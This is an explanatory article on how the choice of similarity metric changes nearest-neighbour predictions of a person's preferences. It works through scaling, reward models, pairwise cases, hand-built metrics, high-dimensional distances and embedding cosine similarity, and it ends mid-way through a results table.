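# Choosing the similarity metric in nearest-neighbour preference prediction

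## How nearest-neighbour prediction of a person's choices works

Nearest-neighbour preference prediction is a way to guess how a person will judge something new from how they judged similar things before. A program keeps a record of the person's past judgments, finds the few made in situations most like the new one, and copies or averages them. It might predict which articles a reader will open, or which of several draft replies a particular user of an AI assistant will like best. The method needs almost no training, but it does need a similarity metric, a rule for measuring how alike two situations are, and changing the metric can reverse the prediction.

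### The task and the voting rules

The program tries to predict the judgments of one person, called the rater. It stores a set of cases, each containing a description of something the rater judged and the judgment itself. When a new item arrives, the program measures its distance to every case. The cases near enough to influence the prediction are called its precedents. The basic method doesn't use other people's judgments.

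The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its section *Case-Based Reasoning*, gives the example of a user who reads or skips articles. Four features describe each article: whether the author is known, whether the thread is new, how long the article is, and where the user sees it. One new article matches a skipped article on all four features, so "skip" is the natural guess. Another new article has no exact match. Six old articles match it on three features, and the user read three of them and skipped the other three. Only the three skipped articles share the new article's length. Someone who thinks length matters most will therefore predict a skip, while someone who thinks length hardly matters will predict a read from the same records.

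The k-nearest-neighbour rule (kNN) finds the k cases closest to the new item, for a fixed number k, and predicts by majority vote of their judgments, or by their average if the judgments are scores. With a small k, one odd judgment can skew the prediction, while a large k includes cases that have little to do with the new item. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that balances these risks by picking, for each new item, the k that minimises C·rₖ + √(ℓ/k), where rₖ is the distance to the k-th neighbour and C and ℓ are constants that the designer sets. The first term grows with k because each further neighbour is at least as far away as the last, and the second shrinks because an average over more noisy judgments is steadier. The program's guarantees assume that items close together under the metric get similar ratings. A bad metric breaks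 that assumption whatever the value of k.

A softer version does away with the cut-off. In the soft nearest-neighbour rule every case votes, with a weight that falls with its distance:

prediction = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²)

Here yᵢ is the judgment in case i (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and dᵢ is its distance from the new item. A case has weight 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1, and 0.02 at distance 2. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and the judgments in the closest cases influence it most.

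*Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, by the economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), uses this rule to model how people form beliefs. They point out that statisticians know the rule as kernel estimation, and that psychologists independently arrived at a very similar formula for how people sort objects into categories. In their version, the metric is defined by giving each feature j its own weight aⱼ, so that d² = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)², where x and x′ are the descriptions of the two items. A feature with zero weight drops out of the comparison, and a feature with a very large weight excludes nearly every case that differs on it.

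In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) classified photographs by looking up similar labelled ones. They compared equal votes, votes that fall with distance, and votes of 1/(2 + rank). As they used more neighbours, accuracy eventually declined under equal and distance-based votes, because remote neighbours kept too much influence, but levelled off under rank-based votes. The differences were small, though. In one comparison, all these rules were between 83.2 and 83.6 per cent accurate.

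### One record, two metrics

The prediction can depend heavily on the metric, as a small example shows. Suppose a rater judges draft replies, and the program describes each draft by its length in words and its number of unsupported claims. The rater has rejected three drafts and approved three. A new draft has 300 words and no unsupported claims.

| Case | Judgment | Words | Unsupported claims | Distance, raw | Distance, scaled |
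|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rejected | 310 | 4 | 10.8 | 2.05 |
| B | rejected | 290 | 3 | 10.4 | 1.54 |
| C | rejected | 320 | 5 | 20.6 | 2.57 |
| D | approved | 520 | 0 | 220.0 | 1.85 |
| E | approved | 150 | 0 | 150.0 | 1.26 |
| F | approved | 450 | 1 | 150.0 | 1.36 |

The obvious metric is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each feature. Draft B differs from the new draft by 10 words and 3 claims, so its distance is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours are B, A and C. All three were rejected, so the prediction is that the person will reject the new draft.

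That result is odd because the new draft has no unsupported claims, and this rater has never rejected a draft with fewer than three. The problem comes from the units. Raw distance treats a difference of three unsupported claims as equal to a difference of three words, and since lengths run into the hundreds of words, length determines almost all of the distance.

A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread. The standard deviations over the six cases are 118.6 words for length and 1.95 for unsupported claims. In Argenziano and Gilboa's notation, this sets each aⱼ to one over the variance of the feature. The rater's record is unchanged, but the nearest neighbours are now E, F and B, at distances 1.26, 1.36 and 1.54, and the prediction is to approve, by two votes to one.

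A different k would not have made the two metrics agree on a prediction. For every k from one to five, the raw distances predict rejection and the scaled distances predict approval. At k = 6 all the cases vote and both metrics give a tie. The soft rule shows the same split, returning 0.78 with scaled distances and practically zero with raw ones. With raw distances it also depends almost entirely on one case, because the weights fall so steeply at distances of ten and more that B alone holds 99.9 per cent of the total. The metric's units therefore determine both which cases are close and how many of them noticeably affect the prediction.

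*Importance of Feature Scaling*, a page from the software library scikit-learn, fits a nearest-neighbour classifier to real wine data with two chemical measurements, one ranging up to about 1,000 and the other up to about 10. Without scaling, the larger-valued measurement dominates the distances. Scaling produces a completely different classifier. According to the same page, scaling can make predictions worse if the features with small values are mostly noise, because it gives the noise more influence.

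In the example, dividing by the standard deviation therefore means assuming that a typical spread in length matters to this rater as much as a typical spread in unsupported claims. That assumption may well be wrong, and the calculation cannot test it, because the standard deviations depend only on the drafts and would be the same if the rater had approved all six. One could instead fit the weights to the rater's judgments.

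### The usual alternative: a reward model

Most systems that predict what people will like use a reward model, a trained function that scores how much people, or one person, should prefer an option, instead of looking up cases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on human comparisons, then train a language model to produce text that scores well.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The Bradley-Terry formula links the choices to scores. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of responses y and z, then

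P(y preferred to z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula treats every item as having a hidden strength, exp(r), which people's choices reflect imperfectly. Training searches for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. When r is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. In current systems the features usually come from a pretrained language model. Engineers replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, then adjust all the parameters together.

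The rater in the example never compared two drafts directly, but pairing each approved draft with each rejected one gives nine comparisons to train on. A linear reward model would have two weights, one for length and one for unsupported claims. If training set the length weight to 0 and the unsupported-claims weight to −1, the new draft would score 0 and draft B would score −3, and the formula would give a 95 per cent chance that the rater prefers the new draft to B. Liu and colleagues stress that only differences between scores are meaningful here, so such a model can rank drafts but needs a separate threshold to classify them as approved or rejected. After training, the six cases are no longer needed, because whatever the model learned from them is stored in the two weights.

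A reward model trained on everyone's choices together can fail individual users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward function scores the two replies about equally, which suits neither user. Nearest-neighbour prediction avoids this problem by using only the rater's own cases, but a trained model can avoid it too. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) presents a reward model that learns common features from many people, then adapts to a new person using a few dozen pairs that person has ranked. Wanting personal predictions is therefore not enough to justify using nearest-neighbour prediction.

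### Why someone might prefer to look up cases

The better reasons for using this method are that people can check its predictions and dispute them. A person who doubts the predicted approval in the example can see that it rests on E, F and B, read those drafts, and object that E is a poor comparison because it is half the length of the new one. A reward model with two weights is just as easy to inspect, but one with billions of parameters offers no similar way to check a prediction. The list of precedents does not, however, explain why the metric placed those cases close to the new one. The reason is plain when the metric uses two features, but it may not be when the metric is built on thousands of numbers.

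Stored cases are also easy to change. Geirhos and colleagues added photographs from 64 new categories to a store that already covered 1,000. Without any training, the system classified the new kinds correctly about 87 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on the old kinds changed by no more than 0.04 percentage points. They also used each stored photograph as a query against the rest of the store, counted how often each neighbour contributed to a wrong answer, and reduced the weight of those that did so most often. That raised accuracy from 83.6 to 84.1 per cent under the rank-based vote. A rater's store can likewise be edited by adding this week's judgments, correcting one that the rater now regrets, or lowering the weight of a case that often contributes to wrong predictions.

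Deletion is the simplest of these operations, but deleting a stored case removes all of its influence only if the metric doesn't depend on that case. If the rater withdraws the judgment on B, the program drops the record, D takes B's place among the scaled neighbours, and the vote becomes three to none. But B was also used to compute the standard deviations, so a complete deletion means recomputing them too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a larger version of the same problem. Their system compares photographs using a model already trained on other data, and deleting a photograph from the store doesn't remove anything that model may have learned from it.

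Judged cases can also move from one AI system to another, because the judgments are not trained into a particular model. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting judged examples of how an AI should respond to difficult questions, such as requests for legal advice, and using them as precedents for new questions. These precedents combine the views of experts and the public, but a record of one person's judgments can move between systems in the same way.

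Portability matters most where developers cannot retrain the underlying model, and Ma and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour prediction in that setting. A language model wrote answers to 2,000 questions in various styles, and at each turn the program chose one answer to show from a handful of candidates. It scored each candidate by averaging the user's past ratings of nearby answers, and added a bonus for answers whose ratings were still uncertain so that it kept exploring. The researchers measured the total shortfall from the best possible rating. With ten candidates per turn and only each user's own history as data, the shortfall was 1,207, against 1,561 for the better of two linear methods and 2,817 for random choice. With two candidates, the lead was much narrower, at 2,420 against 2,561.

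The users in that test were invented, which weakens the result as evidence about people. Their ratings came from a fixed table, and some of the tastes in it are strange. One group, for example, dislikes verbose answers and concise ones, yet likes answers written to be both verbose and concise. Linear methods handle such combinations badly, so the table probably favoured nearest neighbours. The experiment shows that the method can learn one user's tastes from that user's feedback alone, but not that it would beat a well-trained reward model.

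Nearest-neighbour voting can be less accurate than a classifier trained on the same representation. On the photographs, it reached 83.5 per cent, while a simple linear classifier reached 86.3 per cent. Because this test predicted image labels rather than preferences, the gap for a person's choices could be larger, smaller or reversed.

### Where the metric comes from

Metrics fall into three broad groups. With hand-chosen features, a person decides which properties of a case to record and how much each should count, as with length and unsupported claims above. With a pretrained embedding, a model trained on other data turns each case into a list of numbers, and the program compares the lists. With a learned metric, the designer fits the weights, or some other transformation of the description, to recorded choices.

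Embeddings are the easiest option to adopt and the hardest to inspect. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* describes an embedding as a list of numbers such that a small distance between two lists suggests that the texts are related. The company's two current models return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. It recommends comparing the lists by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, and notes that for its embeddings this ranks neighbours identically to Euclidean distance, so the choice of distance formula matters little. The choice of model can matter a great deal, because what counts as related depends on the model's training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model that learned to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct answer.

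Choosing a similarity metric is especially hard when predicting choices, because two statements on opposite sides of a political dispute can share a topic, a style and most of their words. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) distinguish semantic similarity, which ordinary embeddings measure, from preferential similarity, under which two texts are close if the same person would endorse both. Where people's votes are available, Blair and colleagues use them to learn a metric, in the form of a projection that keeps only a few directions of the embedding.

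Choosing among these families raises two questions. The first is which past choices become precedents under a given metric, and whether the rater would accept them as comparable. The second is whether learning the metric from choices brings back the trained model that case lookup was supposed to replace. Two weights set by hand encode very little of a rater's taste, but a projection fitted to thousands of votes may encode a good deal of it. Deleting a case from the store would then leave its influence on the metric in place.

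## Describing cases with hand-chosen features

The features of a case can't be weighted until someone decides what a case describes. When a user of an AI assistant approves a draft reply, they approve it as an answer to a particular request, often after rejecting another draft. A program could compare requests, drafts, or pairs of drafts, and it will find different precedents depending on which it compares.

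### Situations, options and pairs

*Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) treats a case as a decision problem, the act someone chose and the result. Their original theory measured similarity only between problems. In it, a person evaluates an act by adding up its past results, giving more weight to those from problems like the present one. This works when the same acts recur, such as reading or skipping an article, but an act with no history gets a default value of zero, and almost every draft reply is new. The 1997 version therefore measures similarity between problem-act pairs, so a buyer's experience with one house can count towards a different house in the same neighbourhood.

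A metric that adds the similarity of the situations to the similarity of the options can miss a useful precedent. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that someone who keeps left in New York has something in common with someone who keeps right in London, because both are on the wrong side of the road. Suppose a program must predict how driving on the left in London will go, and it has stored cases of the other three combinations of city and side. The only useful precedent is driving on the right in New York. But that case differs in both city and side, so any metric that adds a positive amount for each difference will rank it last. A feature for "on the legal side of the road" solves the problem, if someone thinks to include it.

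The third possibility is to store comparisons. In *Preference-Based CBR*, Hüllermeier and Schlegel record that a person preferred one solution to another for a given problem. (CBR is case-based reasoning, an older field that studies how to solve problems by looking up past ones.) A cook can say which of two dishes tastes better without knowing the best possible recipe. Comparisons can also record that the second-best dish was preferred to the third. Hüllermeier and Schlegel tested the idea by labelling songs with moods, using simulated comparisons that were sometimes wrong. Their program retrieved comparisons from the three most similar songs. It did slightly worse than a program that stored the correct labels, and the difference shrank as the number of comparisons per song rose from 7 to 30.

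### Making pairs symmetrical

A program must predict that the rater will choose the same draft whether it lists the pair as (a, b) or (b, a). Ordinary nearest-neighbour voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the program always writes the chosen draft first in its stored cases. Every stored case then has the label "first", so every vote returns "first", and the predicted draft changes when the new pair is reversed.

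A simple repair is to store each choice twice, once in each order. Say the rater chose a draft with no unsupported claims over a draft with three. The program stores (0, 3) with the label "first" and (3, 0) with the label "second". A new pair (1, 2) lies 1.4 from (0, 3) and 2.8 from (3, 0), so the prediction is "first". For (2, 1) the distances swap and the prediction is "second", so the program picks the same draft in either order. Except in ties, this always holds for nearest neighbours as long as the distance treats both positions alike. For classifiers in general, Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020) warn in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* that mirrored copies encourage this symmetry but do not guarantee it. Their remedy is to average the probability of "first" for (a, b) with the probability of "second" for (b, a). A program that is certain of "first" in both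 orders then gives each draft a probability of 0.5.

The symmetry can also go into the similarity formula itself. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derive the following score for a new pair (u, v) and a past pair (u′, v′), where k is an ordinary similarity score between two single options:

s = k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′)

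Resemblance between options in the same position raises the score s, and resemblance across positions lowers it. Swapping u and v reverses the sign, and a past choice with a negative score counts as a vote for the option in the opposite position to the one chosen. If k multiplies the two options' feature values, s reduces to (u − v)(u′ − v′). With one feature, the past pair (0, 3) scores 3 against the new pair (1, 2), and −3 against (2, 1).

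This formula assumes that every option has some underlying value to the rater, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Chau and colleagues suggest that such cycles might occur because something in the description of C matters in a comparison with A but not in one with B. Their score, k(u, u′)k(v, v′) − k(u, v′)k(v, u′), also changes sign when the two options in a pair are swapped, but it allows cycles, and it predicted better than the value-based version on all their real datasets. Because it multiplies similarities, though, a past choice counts only if both of its options resemble options in the new pair, while under the sum one resemblance can be enough. A rater with a few dozen recorded choices may have hardly any in which both options match, so the sum looks like the safer starting point for one person.

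### Neighbours among people

So far the neighbours have been cases from one rater's record. Many recommendation systems instead use other people as neighbours, finding users whose tastes resemble the rater's and predicting from their judgments. Hüllermeier and Schlegel give the example of Mary, whose taste in coffee is unknown, and four people listed in order of their similarity to her. Copying the ranking of Anne, the most similar, puts cappuccino at the top of Mary's list, while pooling all four rankings puts latte there.

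The Kendall-tau distance, a popular measure of how alike two people are, counts the pairs of items that they rank in opposite orders. Anne and Lisa disagree on one of the six pairs of coffees, while Anne and Peter disagree on all six. *Near-Neighbor Methods in Random Preference Completion* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proved that in a plausible model of choice this distance picks the wrong neighbours.

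In this model, people and items are points on a line from −1 to 1, and people tend to prefer items near them. Choices are partly random and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with an item's score equal to minus its distance from the person. A person at 0 choosing between items at −0.5 and 1 picks the nearer item 62 per cent of the time. A second person at the same point does too, but because both choose partly at random, they disagree in 47 per cent of trials. Someone at −0.5 picks that item 82 per cent of the time and disagrees with the first person in only 42 per cent of trials. If two people pick an item with probabilities a and b, they disagree with probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. When a is above one half, this is smallest when b is as large as possible, not when b equals a. The Kendall-tau distance therefore favours people with more decided tastes over people with the same tastes.

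The theorem covers people in the outer half of the line, except those right at the ends. In a large population, someone at 0.7 gets neighbours close to 1, and more data doesn't help, even if everyone ranks every item. Katz-Samuels and Scott had earlier proved that the method works when people choose without any randomness, so the randomness causes the failure.

To fix this, Liu, Wu and colleagues propose comparing two people by how much each disagrees with everybody else. Two people with the same tastes should disagree with any third person equally often, however noisy their choices are. Liu, Wu and colleagues proved that this method works in one dimension, and it beat both the Kendall-tau method and a standard recommendation method on film ratings from Netflix. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Non-Parametric Learning to Rank* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), sensibly cautions that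 a real system using Kendall-tau may be failing for other reasons, and that its owner should first check whether the model fits the data.

The theorem does not apply to a program that compares one rater's cases by their descriptions, because none of the distances depend on noisy choices. It becomes relevant once someone adds other people's judgments, whether to find similar raters or as features of the items. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Mechanisms for Case-Based Reasoning* (Cunningham, 2008) calls such features external. A film's external description is the list of ratings that users gave it, while its internal description covers things like genre, director and running time.

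### Building the metric by hand

Case-based reasoning has a standard recipe for turning an internal description into a metric. Stahl, in *Approximation of Utility Functions by Learning Similarity Measures*, sets it out as the local-global principle. The designer writes a local similarity for each attribute, which compares two values of that attribute alone, and gives each attribute a weight. The global similarity of a new item q and a past case c is usually the weighted sum

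Sim(q, c) = Σ wᵢ · simᵢ(qᵢ, cᵢ)

For attributes with named values, the local similarity is a table with an entry for every pair of values. For numbers, it is a function of the difference between the two values, and this function need not be symmetrical. For example, a shopper who asks for a computer at a certain price will be happy with a cheaper one, so any lower price can have a similarity of 1, while similarity falls as the price rises above the requested one. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) still gives the same weighted sum, alongside a similarity computed from embeddings.

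We can illustrate this with two of the past drafts from the earlier example, adding tone as a third attribute. The new draft is formal, has 300 words and makes no unsupported claims. Suppose the designer's table gives formal and neutral tones a similarity of 0.6, similarity in length falls by 0.1 for every 50 words of difference, and similarity in unsupported claims falls by 0.2 for each claim.

| Attribute | Weight | Draft F (approved) | Local similarity | Draft A (rejected) | Local similarity |
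|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.2 | neutral | 0.60 | formal | 1.00 |
| Length | 0.3 | 450 words | 0.70 | 310 words | 0.98 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.73 | | 0.59 |

F is the closer precedent, which suggests approval. With equal weights, A would score 0.73 and F 0.70, so the closer precedent would be A, which was a rejection.

Which case is nearest also depends on how the metric combines differences between attributes. Cunningham compares the point (1, 1) with (5, 1) and (4, 4). Adding up the differences makes (5, 1) nearer, at 4 against 6, and so does Euclidean distance, at 4 against 4.24. Cubing the differences, adding them and taking the cube root makes (4, 4) nearer, at 3.78 against 4, because higher powers give more weight to large differences.

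A weighted sum also assumes that each attribute matters independently of the others, which is why it failed on the driving example. Stahl's solution is the virtual attribute, an extra attribute that records a relationship between others. In his example, a program must recognise squares. Length and width are little use separately, so the designer adds their ratio.

### Who chooses the attributes and weights

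The designer usually writes the similarity function. Stahl lists several problems with this: an attribute with ten named values needs a table of 100 entries, mistakes are hard to spot, and the designer may not understand the domain. Experts understand the domain but seldom have experience writing similarity functions, so someone has to translate what they say into one.

Experts can supply many features of a case, including several that a layperson might miss. In the Case Repositories project, Feng and colleagues collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law, many of them from an online forum, and discussed them with 20 legal experts in six workshops. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company who sold user data and wanted a legal strategy. The experts said the right kind of answer depended on where the company operated, whether advertisers also collected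 data, whether minors played, what kind of data was involved, and how the terms of service were worded.

But the experts listed attributes without saying how much each should count, such as the involvement of minors relative to the wording of the terms, or how similar two kinds of data are, so the list is not a metric. The researchers used it to have GPT-4 rewrite the original questions along each dimension, for example by changing whether the advertisers shared their data with the company, and planned to have members of the public rate possible answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that cases with common dimensions might lead an AI system to extrapolate along them. How much each dimension counts would then depend on the model rather than on a formula that anyone can read. The list is also specific to its question. Whether minors play the game is irrelevant to a dispute with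 a landlord, so a store that covers the law in general would need either many attributes that are blank for most cases or a separate metric for each kind of question.

The rater is the obvious person to ask for feature weights when predicting that rater's choices, but the stated weights may be wrong. Someone can sincerely say that length doesn't matter and still reject every long draft. Stahl thinks people find it easier to say which of two retrieved cases is more useful, and a program can fit the weights to those answers.

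### Bad scales, irrelevant features and too many dimensions

Cunningham rescales every numeric feature to run from 0 to 1 so that word counts and other large numbers don't dominate the distance. In a small store, one extreme value can greatly change the rescaled differences. If the drafts run from 150 to 520 words, a difference of 150 words becomes 0.41 after rescaling. If the rater then judges a single draft of 5,000 words, the same difference becomes 0.03, and length has almost no effect on the distance.

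Irrelevant features do harm even when every feature is scaled perfectly. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and has nothing to do with the rater's taste. The difference between two independent values has variance 2, so the feature adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two cases, with a variance of 8. Fifty such features add 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 8) = 20. Suppose also that one past case matches the new item exactly on the only feature the rater cares about, and another is two standard deviations away on it. That difference adds only 4 to the second case's squared distance, which is little compared with the noise. The second case therefore comes out closer about 43 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent.

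Giving each of the fifty features a weight of 0.1 in the squared distance would cut that error to about 5 per cent. Weights are therefore worth getting roughly right, but the designer has to know which features to give low weights.

The same arithmetic leads to a more general problem called distance concentration. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) define it as the tendency of all distances in high-dimensional data to become almost equal. With m independent features of this kind, the squared distance has an average of 2m and a standard deviation of √(8m). The standard deviation is therefore 141 per cent of the average for one feature, 20 per cent for 50, and 4.5 per cent for 1,000.

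The original source for the general result is Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* They divide the distance, or some fixed power of it, by its average, and prove that if the variance of this ratio falls to zero as dimensions increase, then for any ε > 0, however small, the probability that

farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance

approaches 1. In the example above, the variance of the squared distance divided by its average is 2/m, so the condition holds. They also simulated a million evenly spread points. In one dimension the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions it was only four times as far. Correlated features gave almost the same result.

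*What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the gap between the nearest and farthest points need not shrink to zero; it grows more slowly than the nearest distance. This matters for the soft rule because its weights, exp(−d²), depend on absolute gaps. With fifty irrelevant features, noise typically makes the squared distances of two cases differ by about 24, which gives one of them more than twenty billion times the weight of the other. One case therefore decides the vote more or less by accident, even though the distances look nearly equal.

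Beyer and colleagues also describe data for which nearest neighbours remain meaningful in many dimensions. If the points form tight clusters and the new item falls inside one, the points in that cluster are much closer to it than the rest. If a few underlying quantities determine all the features, distances behave as they would in a few dimensions. For example, points on a flat plane kept the contrast between near and far neighbours however many coordinates described them. A rater's drafts may well have such a structure, but this needs checking. Beyer and colleagues suggest comparing the nearest case's distance with the average distance. If the nearest case is not much closer than average, it may not be a useful precedent.

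### What the rater can contest

The best argument for hand-chosen features is that the rater can read the whole calculation. In the table above, 0.40 of F's 0.73 comes from unsupported claims, 0.21 from length and 0.12 from tone. A rater who thinks that a formal and a neutral draft are nothing alike can change the 0.6 and see which predictions change. This works for three attributes and perhaps for ten, but nobody is going to review a hundred weights one at a time.

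The main drawback of hand-chosen features is that anything nobody listed cannot affect the prediction. If the rater hates jokes but no feature records humour, a serious draft and a joking one can be at distance zero, and the program will treat them as a perfect match. Opposite judgments on cases with identical descriptions suggest a missing feature, although they may only mean that the rater was inconsistent. A dislike that rarely comes into play may not produce such a conflict for months.

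Adding the missing attribute used to mean going back through every stored case by hand. Language models can now do much of this work. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) describes a system that keeps past cases as plain text and uses a model to look for the relevant factors only when a new case arrives. In tests on invented credit card applications, the models could handle a small number of factors but did worse as the number grew. The system, which combines the models with formal rules, beat its baseline only when the new case had many factors. When extraction is easy, people may list every attribute that might matter, but each irrelevant one adds noise to the distances unless somebody gives it a low weight.

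## Using pretrained embeddings

With a pretrained embedding, nobody has to list attributes. A joking draft and a serious one will usually get different embeddings even if nobody thought of humour. But a rater's dislike of jokes affects the prediction only if humour changes the embeddings enough to alter which cases are nearest.

### Cosine similarity

Most programs compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their length. For lists x and y,

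cos(x, y) = Σ xⱼyⱼ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of x. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and doubling every number in one of them changes nothing. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. Many models return lists of length 1, for which

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos(x, y)

which is why cosine and Euclidean distance give the same ranking. The narrow range of these distances causes trouble for the soft rule, though. If the cosines between a rater's texts run from 0.5 to 0.9, the weights exp(−d²) run only from 0.37 to 0.82, and the prediction ends up close to the rater's overall approval rate. The designer has to multiply d² by some constant to make near cases count for much more than remote ones.

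For some learned embeddings, cosine similarity is arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for certain linear models. Suppose a model predicts a rating by multiplying each of a user's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adding up the products. If we multiply every film's first number by ten and divide every user's first number by ten, the predictions stay the same. But two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98.

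Most text-embedding models avoid this problem because developers train them with cosine as the score. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen similarity formulas on nineteen models. In ten of the models, including most of those built for search and similarity, the variance was spread fairly evenly across dimensions. On these, the best alternative to cosine raised the rank correlation with the correct similarity labels by 0.001 on average. On the other nine, where a single dimension held more than 1 per cent of the variance, the best alternative raised it by 0.055. That share is easy to check on one's own stored cases, but for most current embedding models a different formula won't help. The tests measured similarity of meaning, which may not be what the rater cares about.

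### What the models place close together

Developers usually train embedding models by contrastive learning. Each training example has a query q, a text d⁺ that counts as relevant to it, and several that do not. A typical loss, which training tries to minimise, is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, d)/τ) ]

where the sum covers the relevant text and the irrelevant ones, and τ is a small constant. The loss falls when the query moves closer to the relevant text and away from the others. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a widely used family of models trained on relevant and irrelevant documents in this way. Two essays on opposite sides of a dispute are both good results for a search on the topic, so training for search gives little reason to separate them.

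*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding methods learn what a word means from the words around it, so a sentence and its negation can have a high cosine similarity. Laugier, Bonald and Vadapalli (2023), in *KNNs of Semantic Encodings for Rating Prediction*, found a cosine of 0.94 between "I love DiCaprio" and "I hate DiCaprio". Their program predicted a user's ratings by finding other users who had written similar sentences in reviews. One remedy they tried was to count a match against the two users' similarity if one sentence came from a review with at least four stars and the other from a review with at most two. A preference predictor can't do this for a new draft reply, because the reply's rating is what it has to predict.

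### Semantic and preferential similarity

Blair and colleagues give an example in which semantic and preferential similarity conflict. One participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and keeps nearly everything else. An agreeing version says in different words that legislation should stay free of religious influence. The embedding model sentence-T5-XL gives the reversed version a higher similarity to the original (0.87) than it gives the agreeing version (0.82).

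To explain this, they split each embedding into two parts at right angles to each other. One part, S, carries stance and values. The rest, W, carries wording, style and topic, which they call nuisance. Let a be the embedding of the participant's own text (the anchor), p that of a text the participant prefers, and q that of one they like less, all of length 1. The cosine ranks p and q correctly if its margin, cos(a, p) − cos(a, q), is positive. For lists of length 1 the cosine is just the sum of products, written a·p, so

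cos(a, p) − cos(a, q) = a·(p − q) = a_S·(p_S − q_S) + a_W·(p_W − q_W)

The dot product of an S part with a W part is zero because the two are orthogonal. The margin is therefore the sum of a preference part and a nuisance part, and the cosine weights them equally.

We can see the effect with three made-up coordinates, one for stance and two for wording. The anchor is at (0.28, 0.96, 0).

| Text | Stance | Wording | Cosine with anchor |
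|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, similar words | 0.28 | 0.77, 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Disagrees, different words | −0.28 | 0.58, 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Agrees, different words | 0.28 | 0.58, 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Disagrees, same words | −0.28 | 0.96, 0 | 0.84 |

In the first two rows, the agreeing text scores 0.34 higher, with 0.16 coming from stance and 0.18 from wording, so wording alone would rank the texts correctly. In the last two rows, stance still contributes 0.16, but wording contributes −0.37, so the disagreeing text scores 0.21 higher. People who share an opinion often share vocabulary, so pairs like the first are common in real discussions and make cosine look better at predicting preferences than it is.

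Blair and colleagues compare this with an ideal-point model, in which a person prefers the option closer to a point representing their ideal. If the ideal is a_S, and the value of a text x is −‖a_S − x_S‖², then p beats q by

2a_S·(p_S − q_S) + ‖q_S‖² − ‖p_S‖²

The first term is twice the preference part of the cosine margin. Cosine omits the other two terms, which depend only on the texts, and adds a nuisance part that is not in the model.

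### The test on deliberation data

Blair and colleagues tested embeddings on 11 datasets from online deliberation and opinion surveys, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. The topics included abortion, Brexit, campus protests and a minimum wage. Participants wrote their own opinions and voted on or rated statements by other people or an AI system. The researchers built 1.46 million triplets from these responses, each with a text by the participant, a statement they rated higher and one they rated lower.

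Similarity predicted approval in the eight datasets with agree-or-disagree votes. The researchers sorted statements into fifths by their cosine similarity to the participant's own text. For all four models they tried, the approval rate was about 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar.

They then built 875 hard triplets to find the source of that signal. GPT-4o rewrote participants' texts once with the opposite stance in nearly the same words and once with the same stance in different words. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets in which the preferred text scores closer to the anchor, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

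| Model | Natural triplets (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
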